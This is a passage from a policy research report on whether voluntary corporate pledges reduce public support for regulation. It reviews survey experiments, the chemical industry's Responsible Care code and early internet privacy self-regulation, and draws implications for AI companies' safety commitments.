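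This distinction matters for AI because many proposals would turn voluntary promises, such as a pledge to hire outside auditors, into legal duties. Such a pledge might well make people less keen on banning advanced models, but an experiment that measures only support for a ban can't show whether the pledge also reduces support for compulsory audits.

### A real law in Switzerland

A Swiss study avoids some of these problems because it concerned a law its respondents were going to vote on. The Responsible Business Initiative would have required companies based in Switzerland to respect human rights and environmental standards abroad as well as at home, and made them liable in Swiss courts for harm they caused in other countries. *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer, 2021) reports a survey experiment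 with a nationally representative sample of 1,564 people. About 60% initially supported state intervention. Corporate self-regulation lowered that support, but only credible initiatives lowered it substantially.

*What does the public think about corporate responsibility?* (2019) reports a survey of the Swiss public that Bernauer's team ran in November 2018. In it, 60% said they would vote for the initiative and 18% against. The researchers gave randomly chosen groups arguments for it, arguments against it, or both. In a hypothetical scenario where companies took strong voluntary measures, the predicted yes vote dropped to between 50% and 55%.

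A fall of 5 to 10 percentage points is modest compared with the 20 points among Audubon affiliates, but it could decide a referendum. The proposed law was also less drastic than a ban, which makes it harder to argue that support fell only because the proposal was extreme. More than half of the respondents (53%) thought that what companies were already doing abroad was inadequate, so the effect depended on companies taking action that most people believed they had not yet taken.

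A very narrow majority of voters backed the initiative in November 2020 (Laruffa and Martinelli, 2022, *Neoliberal globalization, hegemonic crisis, and the struggle for a countermovement*), but it failed because most cantons rejected it. The yes vote was within the range that the researchers had predicted for strong voluntary action. This match is weak evidence, because two years of campaigning came between the prediction and the vote, parliament had prepared a weaker alternative, and nobody knows how many voters thought that companies had improved.

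### What makes a promise credible

In Kolcava's account, as in the formula in the previous section, the more people think companies have already done, the less regulation they want. They judge what companies have done by whether the measures look effective and the companies seem sincere. Most citizens cannot inspect a factory or a supply chain, so they rely on shortcuts, such as whether a promise fits the company's financial interest. For example, a promise to cut packaging is easier to believe from a supermarket that saves money by using less of it than from one that profits from packaged salads.

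In late 2019, Kolcava tested the effect of attacks on that credibility in an experiment with 2,112 Swiss adults. One group read a neutral text about parliamentary procedure. A second read real claims by retailers or car importers, for example that retailers would cut plastic packaging by 12,000 tonnes, nearly 5% of the plastic waste from Swiss households. The third read the same claims followed by what looked like a magazine article accusing the companies of greenwashing, or making themselves look greener than they were.

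People who read the accusation believed it, rating the companies' measures 0.68 points less effective on a seven-point scale than the group that had read the neutral text. But their support for compulsory reporting was just 0.16 points higher than among people who had read only the companies' claims, a barely significant difference, and their support for strict legal limits was no higher.

One reason may be that the claims had not reduced demand much in the first place. Among people who read about car importers, the accusation raised support for compulsory reporting by 0.24 points compared with the neutral text and by 0.27 compared with the claims alone, so the claims by themselves lowered it by only about 0.03 points. The claims were real and fairly limited promises by two industries, and they had far less effect than the hypothetical promises in Malhotra and colleagues' survey. Demand for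 limits on disposable plastic was also already high, which left little room for it to rise. People who read that retailers were misleading them also became more inclined to hold consumers responsible for plastic waste, by 0.42 points, so disappointment with companies does not automatically lead people to demand a law.

The average effect was small, but responses differed by political views. People on the left and people with strong environmental views became less supportive of regulation after reading the companies' claims. People on the right became slightly more supportive, though that change could be due to chance. As in the American results, voluntary action had the most effect on people who most wanted regulation. Kolcava did not assign people's politics at random, so another difference between left and right could explain the pattern.

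The greenwashing result is mildly encouraging for AI companies that want to avoid a law. Critics who show that a safety pledge is weak may damage trust in the company without reviving much demand for regulation. But Kolcava measured opinion within minutes of people reading a single article, and a long campaign or a visible failure could have a quite different effect.

### Thinking that enough has been done

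In all these experiments people learned something about companies, so it is hard to know which of their beliefs changed. They may have decided that the problem was shrinking, or come to view companies more favorably. Werfel (2017), in *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy*, came closer to isolating the belief that enough is already being done, because his experiments didn't involve companies. He asked randomly chosen people in Japan to report what they did at home to save energy, and they were then less likely to support a carbon tax than people he had not asked. They had learned nothing new about climate change or anyone's honesty, and had only recalled their own efforts. Werfel attributes the effect to a perception of sufficient progress.

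*Priming for individual energy efficiency action crowds out support* (Knook, Dorner and Stahlmann-Brown, 2022) reports a similar effect in an experiment with 1,846 owners of small rural properties in New Zealand. Some of the owners first read about the importance of saving energy and reducing waste. According to Landcare Research's *Crowding out*, this reduced their support for national climate policy but was less likely to reduce their support for policies to protect native wildlife. Support fell mainly for policies on the problem they had read about, so they were apparently not just tired of being asked to do things for the environment.

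Both results could also reflect a sense of unfairness. A carbon tax costs survey respondents money, as does a rise in petrol prices, one of the policies in the New Zealand study. People who have just listed their own sacrifices may feel that they have done their share and that it is unfair to ask for more, even if they still think the country as a whole has done far too little. *Moderating spillover* gives some support to this reading. In its experiments, thinking about one's own sustainable behaviour rarely reduced support for climate policy, and did so only when the policy appeared to put the costs on individuals instead of industry.

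If a sense of progress explains Werfel's result, then news that AI companies are testing and withholding their models could produce the same sense and lower demand for a law. If people were instead objecting to taking on a further burden, the result has little bearing on AI, because most voters have made no sacrifice for AI safety and would expect companies to pay most of the cost of regulation.

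## Experiments that find no effect or the opposite

The 10-point fall that Malhotra and colleagues found among ordinary Americans appeared when people imagined every company in an industry changing its behavior. Real news of self-restraint more often concerns one company and comes from its own publicity. Kim and colleagues tested such news in two experiments with more than 2,800 participants, chosen to resemble the American population. A single company's efforts did not lower support for regulation in either experiment. The researchers had registered their plans in advance, which made it harder to pick out the most striking result afterwards.

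### Coca-Cola and bottle deposits

Kim and colleagues ran an experiment on bottle bills, laws that add a small deposit to the price of a bottle and refund it when the buyer returns the bottle. They randomly chose some participants to read about Coca-Cola's public pledges on plastic waste. They also told some participants that the company supported a proposed bottle bill, told others that it opposed the bill, and told the rest nothing about its position. The researchers did not have to deceive anyone, because Coca-Cola has backed such bills in some places and fought them in others.

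The pledges had no statistically significant effect on support for the bill. They improved participants' opinion of Coca-Cola's morality and credibility, but did not make the company more persuasive, whether it argued for the bill or against it. This is evidence against the fear that a company can use the public trust it gains from a voluntary programme to fight a law. A good reputation might still help the company's lobbyists with legislators, but the experiment did not test this.

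Kim and colleagues picked plastic waste because they thought opinions would be easier to shift on an issue where Democrats and Republicans broadly agree that something must be done. The choice may instead have made opinions harder to shift, because one company's pledges will not change much if most people have already made up their minds about plastic. Kolcava suspected something similar of his Swiss respondents.

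### Walmart and insecticides

Kim and colleagues designed the other experiment to make opinion as easy to move as possible. They chose neonicotinoids, insecticides that harm bees, because few people have firm views about them and because Malhotra and colleagues had found their largest effect on that issue. The text described Walmart's efforts and mentioned the backing of Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, to make those efforts more believable. All participants also read arguments against regulation, so that nobody would feel awkward about opposing it. The researchers then asked about a ban on lawn and garden use, a complete ban, and a labelling requirement.

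Support was about 3 points higher on a 100-point scale among people who had read about Walmart than among people who had not. When the researchers instead compared each person's own answers, support rose by about 5 points. Individual answers typically lay some 20 points from the average, so the 3-point difference is about a seventh of a standard deviation. Kim and colleagues consider an effect of this size too small to matter in practice.

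Walmart's restraint may not have caused the rise. The text drew on publicity from both Walmart and Friends of the Earth, and an environmental group's concern about bees might raise support for a ban even if no retailer had acted. Separating the two effects would require another set of participants who read the Friends of the Earth material without the news about Walmart.

### Two beliefs with opposite effects

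Kim and colleagues also found that participants who had read about Walmart thought the company was less likely to oppose the rules, a belief associated with more support for them. These participants were also more inclined to think that the insecticide problem was already on its way to being solved, a belief associated with less support.

This reasoning is called mediation analysis. It multiplies the text's effect on a belief by the change in support that goes with each point of that belief. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the text raises by 10 points the belief that Walmart would accept the rules, and each point goes with 0.6 points more support. That adds 6 points of support. If the text also raises by 10 points the belief that the problem is under control, and each point goes with 0.3 points less support, that subtracts 3 points, for a net rise of 3.

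The text was the only systematic difference between the groups, so the experiment shows that it changed what people believed. But the researchers did not randomly assign the beliefs themselves, so the link between a belief and support for the rules is only a correlation. People who dislike regulation may say that the problem is under control to justify their dislike, or general confidence in business might produce both the belief and the dislike. If the true figure in the example were 0.1 instead of 0.3, reassurance would have reduced support by 1 point instead of 3, and the randomised comparison would still show the same overall rise of 3 points. The explanation for that rise is therefore a plausible hypothesis rather than a finding.

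An American experiment on climate change produced a similar pattern. According to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Private sector action may be linchpin to conservative support on climate change* (2021), conservatives and moderates who read about companies cutting their emissions came to see such measures as feasible and effective, which raised their support for reducing emissions. They also became less worried about climate change, which lowered their support for government policy, and the two effects roughly cancelled. This is more evidence that a small average effect can hide larger opposing ones, though it too depends partly on mediation analysis. It also shows that when companies accept costs to address a problem, people can become less worried about it rather than more.

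### A replication with a different result

Kim and colleagues also repeated the test of industry-wide action that had produced the large falls in support. They found no significant effect in their full sample. Among participants who passed a manipulation check, a question that tests whether they had taken in the information, support fell by less than 2 points out of 100, and the fall was only marginally significant.

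This result is a more serious challenge to crowding out than either of the single-company results, because the experiment repeated the condition in which the effect should have been strongest. Malhotra and colleagues did find the fall again in their 2018 follow-up experiments, so this result doesn't show that the original was a fluke. One possible explanation is that public beliefs had changed in between. Corporate responsibility had become a regular subject in the news, and Kim and colleagues were concerned that people might already assume companies were acting, in which case they would learn little from being asked to imagine it.

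That explanation is a guess, and the conflict remains unresolved. An industry-wide pledge probably reduces the general public's demand for regulation by between 0 and 10 points. The effect of real pledges seems more likely to be in the lower half of that range, because they are less complete and less believable than hypothetical ones.

### Laws that require what a company already does

In *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, law professors David Dana and Janice Nadler reported two studies and concluded that when a company announces a change in its practices, support for a law requiring the same practice can rise. The American Bar Foundation's *Public Opinion, Private Governance, and the Influence of Source Credibility* introduces their project with an example. If McDonald's stops selling eggs from caged hens, its customers might become more willing to support a law against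 cages, or they might decide that no law is needed.

Kim and colleagues describe the increase as moderate and found mainly among conservatives. Dana and Nadler hypothesised that a company's decision prompts people to recognise that an issue needs regulation. Another possibility is that conservatives trust a large company's judgement more than an activist's, so a practice they had thought of as a left-wing cause starts to look like ordinary business. Dana and Nadler suggest that legislators could mention corporate endorsements when informing the public about a bill.

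A rise in support for regulation among conservatives could matter more than its size suggests. In Baron's model, whether a bill passes depends on the legislators who are nearly willing to vote for it, and in the United States a bill to regulate business usually has to win over some of them from the right. A pledge that made liberals slightly less keen on regulation and conservatives slightly more so might therefore help the bill even if average national support didn't change. It could also hurt the bill if the liberals who lost interest were the people who would have organised the campaign for it.

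### Swiss voters and companies' claims

In Kolcava's experiment, an accusation of greenwashing weakened people's belief in the companies' measures but did little to revive demand for a law. Participants who read only the companies' claims rated the companies' efforts as stronger than the comparison group did, so they had taken in what they read. But they were no more likely to agree that the measures substantially reduced environmental damage.

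The claims had no significant effect on support for compulsory reporting or for strict legal limits. They also did not increase perceived effectiveness, so the theory gives little reason to expect demand for regulation to fall. The null result is therefore compatible with the possibility that more convincing restraint would reduce demand. The result is also imprecise. Among people who read about retailers, support for compulsory reporting fell by 0.22 points on a seven-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.49 to a rise of 0.05. On a 0 to 100 scale, that is a fall of about 8 points to a rise of about 1, so the experiment cannot exclude an effect nearly as large as the one in the original American study.

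Reassurance may also have affected how people saw consumers' responsibility, rather than their demand for a law. People who read the retailers' claims rated consumers' responsibility for reducing plastic waste 0.31 points lower, perhaps because they felt that the shops were taking care of it and that they could worry less about their own shopping.

Reading the accusation that car importers were exaggerating lowered people's estimates of what new rules would cost consumers by 0.31 points, compared with reading the neutral text. Kolcava's explanation is that companies that have done little so far can still make cheap improvements. This is the opposite of the feasibility argument, in which restraint makes a law look affordable. If people think a company has already made the cheap improvements, they may expect a law to force the expensive ones. The effect did not appear for retailers, so it needs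 another test.

### Monitoring and the threat of a law

Most of these experiments measured whether people wanted a law, as if the alternative were to leave companies alone. Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer (2021), in *Citizen preferences on private-public co-regulation in environmental governance*, let 1,941 Swiss voters choose between mixtures of public and private regulation. The government had set an environmental target, either for the financial sector's investments in fossil fuels or for pesticides on farms. Each respondent picked one proposal for reaching the target from each of five pairs. The proposals varied at random in who decided on the measures, whether companies reported publicly, who checked the reports, and when binding rules would follow if companies missed the target.

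Respondents always chose between two proposals, so a feature that made no difference would appear in the winning one half the time. The table gives some of the actual shares.

| Feature of the proposal | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Companies alone decide | 32% |
| Parliament alone decides | 43% |
| Companies, parliament and campaign groups decide together | 65% |
| Nobody checks companies' reports | 37% |
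| The federal administration checks them | 52% |
| The administration and campaign groups check them | 60% |

Public reporting added 13 percentage points compared with confidential reporting. A threat of binding rules by 2025, about five years after the survey, added 18 points compared with no threat, while the same threat for 2035 added 12 and for 2045 added 5. People who cared most about the environment were especially keen on an early deadline.

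These figures show which features people like, but not whether voluntary action lowers demand for a law, because no participant read that companies had acted. They also suggest a further problem with asking only whether people want a law. A voter who would give companies five years under inspection and then impose rules can't accurately answer yes or no. If that voter said no after hearing about a pledge, the answer might look like crowding out.

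Respondents also made trade-offs between features. Proposals that combined an early threat with checks by both the administration and campaign groups were among the most popular, even when companies' reports stayed secret. Credible inspection might likewise make people more willing to accept a later deadline. If so, an audited pledge would reduce pressure for regulation more than an unaudited one.

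A separate part of the study tested whom people hold responsible for a policy's outcome. Respondents were about 5 percentage points less likely to name parliament among the three most responsible actors when it had adopted a policy drafted by business and campaign groups than when it had set the policy itself. This was true whether the policy succeeded or failed. Legislators who worry about blame therefore have a small reason to let others write the rules, whatever the public thinks of the law.

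### Why the results conflict

The next table sets the main experiments side by side. Points are on a scale from 0 to 100.

| What respondents considered | Who acted | The rule | Change in support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined measures on six issues, US adults | Whole industry | Mostly bans | Down 10–11 points |
| The same measures | Half the industry | Mostly bans | Down 2–3 points |
| Repeat of the industry-wide test | Whole industry | As in the original | None, or down less than 2 points |
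| Coca-Cola's plastic pledges | One company | Bottle deposits | No significant change |
| Walmart's insecticide policy | One company, with an environmental group's backing | Two bans and a labelling rule | Up 3–5 points |
| Announced changes in corporate practice | Individual companies | A law requiring the same practice | Up, mainly among conservatives |
| Swiss retailers' and car importers' claims | Two industries | Compulsory reporting, strict limits | No significant change |

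The share of an industry that takes part explains much of the disagreement between studies. If self-restraint by half an industry lowers public support for regulation by only 2 or 3 points, self-restraint by a single company should lower it by less, so the Coca-Cola result is roughly what we would expect from Malhotra and colleagues' figures. The Swiss result probably arose because readers doubted that the promises would achieve much, even though whole industries made them. Neither factor explains the failed replication.

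The severity of the rule seems to matter less than one might expect, since support also fell for the Swiss initiative on corporate conduct abroad, which was not a ban. How much the law would still change may matter more. When one restaurant chain gives up eggs from caged hens, it shows that a ban on cages is workable, and other companies still use those eggs. If every company gave them up, a ban would be just as workable but would change almost nothing. This explanation fits the pattern, but it is a conjecture because no experiment has directly varied how much a law would still change.

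The effect of voluntary action also varied with people's earlier opinions. It tended to lower support for regulation among those who wanted regulation most and to raise it, if at all, among people on the right, perhaps because people interpret pledges differently. Kolcava and Bernauer (2021), in *Greening the Economy through Voluntary Private Sector Initiatives or Government Regulation?*, surveyed 1,677 Swiss adults and found that those who saw companies and the state as partners were more favourable to self-regulation. Those who thought that one obstructs the other tended to want either companies or the state in charge, but not both. People who see a partnership may see a pledge as the first step towards a law, while others may see it as an attempt to stop one.

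### Where AI companies fit

The White House commitments of 2023 fall between the industry-wide and half-industry scenarios in coverage. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) counts eight commitments and 15 leading companies. Because these were real promises, people could doubt that the companies would keep them. Many were also hard to picture. For example, the July version covered only models more powerful overall than the best then available, and one commitment was to research risks to society. A promise to use 70% recycled plastic is much easier for an ordinary reader to picture. The experimental evidence suggests that pledges like these should lower public support for a law by a few points at most. The accord of September 2026 involved fewer companies but promised outside audits, which could make it more reassuring if people regard auditors hired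 by the companies as independent.

The public also seems harder to reassure about AI. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey experiment in seven countries, respondents on average preferred government authority to private authority and safety to innovation. People who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive of regulation, but trust in technology companies was not significantly associated with support. If people who trust these companies want regulation about as much as everyone else, a pledge may improve a company's image without doing much to reduce demand for regulation, as with Coca-Cola. The survey also found no effect of political ideology, so the rise among conservatives that Dana and Nadler observed may not carry over to AI.

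A company's own safety policy is closer to the cage-free egg case if the proposed law would require every developer to write and follow such a policy. The company has then shown that the rule is workable, and its competitors may not have done the same. The policy would be a weaker argument for a much stricter law, such as a ban on training more powerful models, and some people might take it as a reason to think such a law excessive.

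Withholding a model most resembles the Walmart experiment, in which one company took a real step and readers also received material about the harm. Support for regulation rose slightly, but Walmart's customers did not learn of a new danger from Walmart. An AI company that says its model was too risky to release may alarm people far more, and none of these experiments measured that. The law most likely to gain support is one that would let a public authority block dangerous models, because it would require every company to do what one has just done by choice.

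## The chemical industry's code after Bhopal

Responsible Care, the chemical makers' code that helped inspire the survey experiments, began in the United States in 1988. Since then, Congress has passed several laws on chemicals, and economists have had time to check whether the companies that joined behaved better.

In December 1984, toxic gas leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The following August, a leak at the company's plant in Institute, West Virginia, sent more than 100 people to hospital. The industry's main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), responded in 1985 with a voluntary programme called Community Awareness and Emergency Response. Plants told their neighbours about hazards and worked with local officials to plan for accidents. *Responsible Care*, the text of the CMA's codes, explains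 that the association later widened the programme to cover routine matters such as emissions and waste.

The larger code came from Canada. *Responsible Care* (Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, 2004) describes how Dow Canada measured public opinion at different distances from its plants in the early 1980s. People within six kilometres had views about Dow itself, but people farther away judged it by the reputation of the whole industry. Good conduct therefore did little for a company's image unless its competitors behaved well too. Canada's chemical industry association had written a one-page statement of principles in 1979, and after Bhopal it required every member to sign.

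The American board unanimously adopted its own version in September 1988. The proposal came from the board's Public Perception Committee, according to the minutes (Chemical Manufacturers Association, 1988).

### What members promised and who checked

Each company had to sign ten guiding principles, tell its employees about the commitment and make "good faith efforts" to follow a set of codes. The finished programme had six codes with more than 100 practices, covering pollution, plant safety, workers' health, transport, customers' use of products and relations with neighbours.

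The codes told companies what to do but set no level of performance. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that a company could meet this requirement by using less office paper. The omission was deliberate. At the 1988 meeting, the chairman summarized the board's views on cutting toxic releases, which included avoiding numerical goals for the whole industry.

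Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. A public advisory panel could criticise the draft codes but had no power to reject them. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the programme, but by 2000 it had not expelled anyone for this.

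The programme was also narrower than it looked. In 1990, only 130 of roughly 1,500 American chemical firms took part, though they were mostly large and the association's members made more than half of the industry's output. In Canada, by contrast, the association's members had over 90% of manufacturing capacity.

### What the association hoped to prevent

Moffet and colleagues report that the Canadian association hoped voluntary action would forestall restrictive regulation. Its president warned in 1990 that public mistrust and a belief that the laws were too lax could together bring "harsh and perhaps unmanageable restrictions".

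The American association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, was just as direct in papers for its members. Its *Report on May Regional Executive Contact Meetings on Expanded Public Outreach*, from June 1990, warned that if the industry did not respond to public concern, people would go from having no interest to having "a desire to act and control". That November the board approved a publicity campaign for the code costing about $10 million a year. One stated goal of the campaign was what this report calls crowding out. The association's *Expanded Public Outreach Program on Responsible Care* (1990) lists "a slowing in public desire for regulation" among the changes in opinion that the campaign was supposed to produce.

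Holtzman, the association's vice president for communications, told companies in *Responsible Care Communication* that activists saw stringent regulation as the only answer, and that examples of the industry's own progress were critical to reassuring opinion leaders as well as communities.

The code may still have been more than publicity, since a company can want both fewer accidents and fewer laws. But in 1992 the Chemical Manufacturers Association's own public advisory panel said that some of the industry's lobbying did not fit the code's principles, especially on openness and on reducing the use of toxic chemicals. The association's *Advocacy and Responsible Care* attributed most of the conflict to misunderstandings, including about how a voluntary code relates to mandatory government programmes. *Trust Us, Don't Track Us*, a 1998 report by outside critics, accused the association of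 advertising its openness while fighting bills that would have made companies disclose more. When the critics telephoned chemical companies with seven basic questions about the chemicals at their plants, more than 75% did not provide answers.

### Whether members polluted less

In Maxwell and colleagues' model, firms avoid a law by polluting less. If members of Responsible Care polluted no less than other firms, the code could have held back a law only by changing what people believed.

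King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996, using the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database in which companies must report their emissions. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is. A pound of the most toxic substances counts as much as 5,000 pounds of a mild one such as isopropyl alcohol. They then calculated how much a plant of a given size and type would be expected to release, and compared that with what it did release:

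relative emissions = actual weighted emissions − expected weighted emissions

In a hypothetical example, similar plants release 100 units one year and 90 the next, while one plant releases 120 and then 115. That plant's relative emissions rise from 20 to 25 even though it pollutes less than before.

Firms in the programme started out dirtier than comparable firms and, in a straightforward comparison, improved more slowly. When King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time, which removes any lasting difference between firms, the effect of membership was no longer statistically significant. That test is weak, though, because it relies only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. The industry's total weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. After 1990, firms outside the programme improved faster than before, while members continued at about their old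 pace. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have shifted outside pressure onto non-members. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier.

The code's effect is hard to measure mainly because firms chose whether to join. The code will look less effective than it was if firms with the hardest pollution problems joined to get help, and more effective if firms joined that were going to clean up anyway. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution*, tried to solve this problem with data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. They looked for factors that would push a firm to join without affecting pollution at the plant they were studying. One was the situation of the firm's other plants. For example, if Dow joined because of political pressure over a plant in New Jersey, its Louisiana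 plant would become a participant for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. Another was whether the firm had belonged to the association before the code existed.

By this method, membership raised a plant's weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing roughly three and a half years of that decline. The method assumes that cleaning up one of a firm's plants does not make it much cheaper to clean up the others, which may not always hold. The size of the estimate is also uncertain. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution*, covered fewer plants and found no reduction on average, and in some calculations a rise of 7–9% in air pollution per employee.

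Neither study found that membership reduced pollution, and that conclusion is better supported than the claim that membership increased it. The code may have had more effect on outcomes the studies did not measure, such as emergency planning or transport accidents. King and Lenox suggest that the code might have done harm because membership gave poor performers some protection from critics and lawsuits, which allowed them to make less effort.

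### Adding outside auditors

The association changed the programme after this research began to appear. It responded to Lenox's findings in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) by saying it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. From 2005, every participant needed independent certification, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King writes that, according to a federal report, his work with Lenox played a direct role in improving the programme.

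Certification took the final judgement away from a company's own managers. The *Responsible Care overview*, published by the same association under its present name, the American Chemistry Council, says the audits confirm that a company has implemented the programme's requirements. A company can pass such an audit and still pollute heavily if the requirements do not limit emissions. The unfavourable pollution results come almost entirely from the years without certification, so they are a poor guide to the later programme and a better one to a new code whose members grade themselves.

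Canada's chemical industry brought in outside verification of its code in 1994. Member companies cut their total emissions, excluding carbon dioxide, by 63% between 1992 and 1999 while producing more. But Moffet and colleagues note that compulsory reporting, legal targets and a government-sponsored voluntary scheme also contributed, so we can't tell what verification achieved by comparing Canada with the United States.

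### Whether the code held back a law

Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act in 1986, two years before the American chemical industry adopted its code. The act required companies to report their toxic releases and created local committees to plan for chemical accidents, much as the industry's voluntary 1985 programme had tried to do. If that programme was meant to make a law unnecessary, it failed. It may have shown Congress that such planning was workable, but the similarity between the programme and the act does not prove this.

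Some of the industry's self-restraint was a response to the act, and this influence is easier to trace than the reverse. The first company reports under the act were due in July 1988, and the board discussed the public's reaction to them at the September meeting where it adopted Responsible Care. The chairman advised timing any announcement about reducing releases to coincide with the EPA's publication of the data early the next year, and said the effort might fit best inside the new code. PBS's *Trade Secrets* quotes a Dow executive who said that mandatory disclosure had done more than all other legislation combined to make companies reduce emissions voluntarily.

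The 1990 Clean Air Act amendments are the best-documented case of an industry blocking a bill, but the association did so by lobbying, before it had a code. At the same 1988 meeting, the chairman counted the "prevention of passage of Clean Air legislation" among the association's two major achievements since June. The amendments passed two years later, with the code in place, and required chemical plants to match the best pollution controls already in use at similar plants. President Bush signed them ten days after the board approved its publicity campaign. A new president who wanted a bill probably mattered far more than the industry's promises, though the code could still have softened particular provisions.

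Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976 and did not overhaul it until 2016. The law left tens of thousands of chemicals on the market without requiring tests, and in 1991 a court struck down most of the EPA's attempt to ban asbestos under it. The forty-year delay is weaker evidence that the code forestalled regulation than it appears, because twelve of those years had passed before the code began. The law was also missing from the federal issues listed on the board's September 1988 agenda, which suggests that the association did not see reform as an immediate threat. Industry lobbying and disagreement in Congress can explain much of the remaining delay. The board papers do not mention any legislator or official who thought that the code made reform less urgent.

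Security at chemical plants fits the theory better. In 2002, after the attacks of the previous September, a Senate committee approved a bill to impose security rules on chemical plants, but the full Senate never voted on it. That same year, the association made its own security programme compulsory for members. Congress did not give the Department of Homeland Security power to regulate the plants until 2006, and it then allowed the department to accept private security programmes that met the department's standards. Senators who disliked the 2002 bill could cite the association's programme as a serious voluntary alternative with outside verification. But the industry was also lobbying directly against the bill, and we can't tell from the timing how much either the programme or the lobbying mattered. The association later supported a federal law, which would bind competitors that had stayed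 outside its programme. That is closer to Denicolò's account, in which a firm that has already paid for restraint wants its rivals to bear the same costs.

Basta, writing in the trade magazine *Chemical Processing*, mentions the view that the industry acted after Bhopal to "head off an avalanche of regulation". The documents support this account of the industry's motive. The code could plausibly have delayed legislation once, by about four years, but the documents don't show that it stopped any law.

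### Fewer inspections

Self-restraint can also change how strictly an agency enforces existing laws. In 1991 the EPA started a voluntary programme called 33/50, which asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. Unlike Responsible Care, which an industry association ran, 33/50 was a government programme.

Innes and Sam (2008) found that firms received fewer inspections after joining 33/50 and also reduced their pollution. If inspectors are scarce, an agency may be right to spend less time on companies that are cleaning up. Other governments have made this exchange explicit. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) describe a Mexican programme in which a company that obtains a "clean" certificate can delay inspections and possible fines.

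The danger is that an agency will ease enforcement for firms that have only signed up. Responsible Care shows that firms can join a programme without polluting less, although 33/50 participants did cut their emissions. The public is unlikely to notice either way. Inspectors can visit a plant less often without a vote in Congress or any change in what voters want, so the 33/50 result is evidence about enforcement, not about public demand for regulation.

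### What the public thought

Some opinion data exist, mostly because the association paid for or collected them. According to the November 1990 board paper, the share of Americans who thought the chemical industry was under-regulated rose from 57% in 1980 to 68% in 1988, 72% in March 1990 and 74% in October 1990.

Demand for regulation was therefore already rising when the code began, and the earlier and later figures come from different surveys. Most people could not have heard of the code before April 1990, when the association first advertised it nationally. Only six months of the series are useful as a result, and the two-point rise in those months is small enough to be chance.

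About 35% of people who received a publication carrying the first advertisement remembered seeing it. When interviewers asked readers about the effort, 36% said the industry was heading in the right direction, 36% said they didn't know, 15% wanted to wait and see, and 12% said it wasn't. These answers measure approval of the code, but a person could approve of it and still think the industry needed stricter laws.

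On 6 November 1990, California voters rejected Proposition 128, a sweeping environmental measure that would have restricted pesticides, among much else. The industry had spent nearly $15 million opposing it, three times what it spent against another Californian measure on toxic chemicals in 1986, which passed. That campaign is a more likely reason for the defeat than the industry's code, which had been public for only seven months.

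By 1996, after almost five years of advertising, 24% of Americans had a favourable view of the industry. The Chemical Manufacturers Association's *Strategic Communications Framework*, a board paper from January 1997, credits the campaign with ending a 25-year decline. It notes that the industry's image had not improved in Europe, where companies had adopted the code without a comprehensive publicity campaign. If the paper is right, the advertising did more for the industry's image than the code did. But the paper gives no figure for the public's desire for regulation, the only item in the 1990 plan that would have tested crowding out.

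It does report on 11 focus groups of people living near chemical plants in seven states. No participant had heard of Responsible Care or knew of any improvement in how the plants protected health, safety or the environment. Focus groups are small and do not represent the country, but these were the people with the most reason to pay attention. Sandman, a risk-communication consultant who had spoken to the association about public scepticism in 1990, wrote in *Addressing Skepticism about Responsible Care* (2001) that the industry had "pretty much given up on persuading outsiders that it's meaningful". He thought the code had been much better at improving the industry's performance than at persuading people, but the pollution studies support a less favourable view of its performance.

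The people living closest to chemical plants had never heard of Responsible Care, so it can hardly have changed their demand for regulation much. If the code delayed any law, it most likely did so through legislators and officials, who knew that it existed.

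## Online platforms: codes that delayed law and codes that became law

The record of what officials thought industry promises were worth is clearer for internet companies than in the chemical industry's archives. Officials in Washington cited the internet industry's efforts as their reason for not asking for a law, while officials in Berlin cited its failures as their reason for passing one. *Codification* means turning a voluntary code into law, as legislatures have since done with parts of AI companies' safety policies. The European Union has done something close to this with two codes for online platforms.

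### American websites and privacy

In 1998 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, surveyed commercial websites and found that 92% collected personal information but only 14% disclosed anything about what they did with it. The agency wanted sites to follow four principles: tell visitors what they collect (notice), let them refuse further uses of it (choice), let them see and correct it (access), and keep it safe (security).

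The FTC had no power to impose these principles on ordinary sites. It could act against a company for breaking its own published privacy policy, which made such a policy more binding than most voluntary commitments, but it could not make a company publish one. It asked Congress for a law to protect children, and Congress passed one later that year. For everybody else, it advised Congress to hold off on a law "in light of industry efforts at that time", according to the FTC's *Privacy Online* (2000). It also warned that the government might need more authority if the industry did not develop broad and effective programmes by the end of 1998. The main programmes were privacy seals, badges for sites that adopted certain practices and accepted monitoring.

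A year later, Mary Culnan, a professor at Georgetown University, found that only 10% of busy sites posted disclosures that touched on all four principles. Most FTC commissioners still chose to give self-regulation more time. In February and March 2000, the FTC ran its own survey.

| | Random sample of busy sites (335) | Most popular sites (91) |
|---|---|---|
| Collect personal information | 97% | 99% |
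| Post any privacy disclosure | 88% | 100% |
| Meet the notice and choice principles | 41% | 60% |
| Meet all four principles, at least in part | 20% | 42% |
| Display a privacy seal | 8% | 45% |

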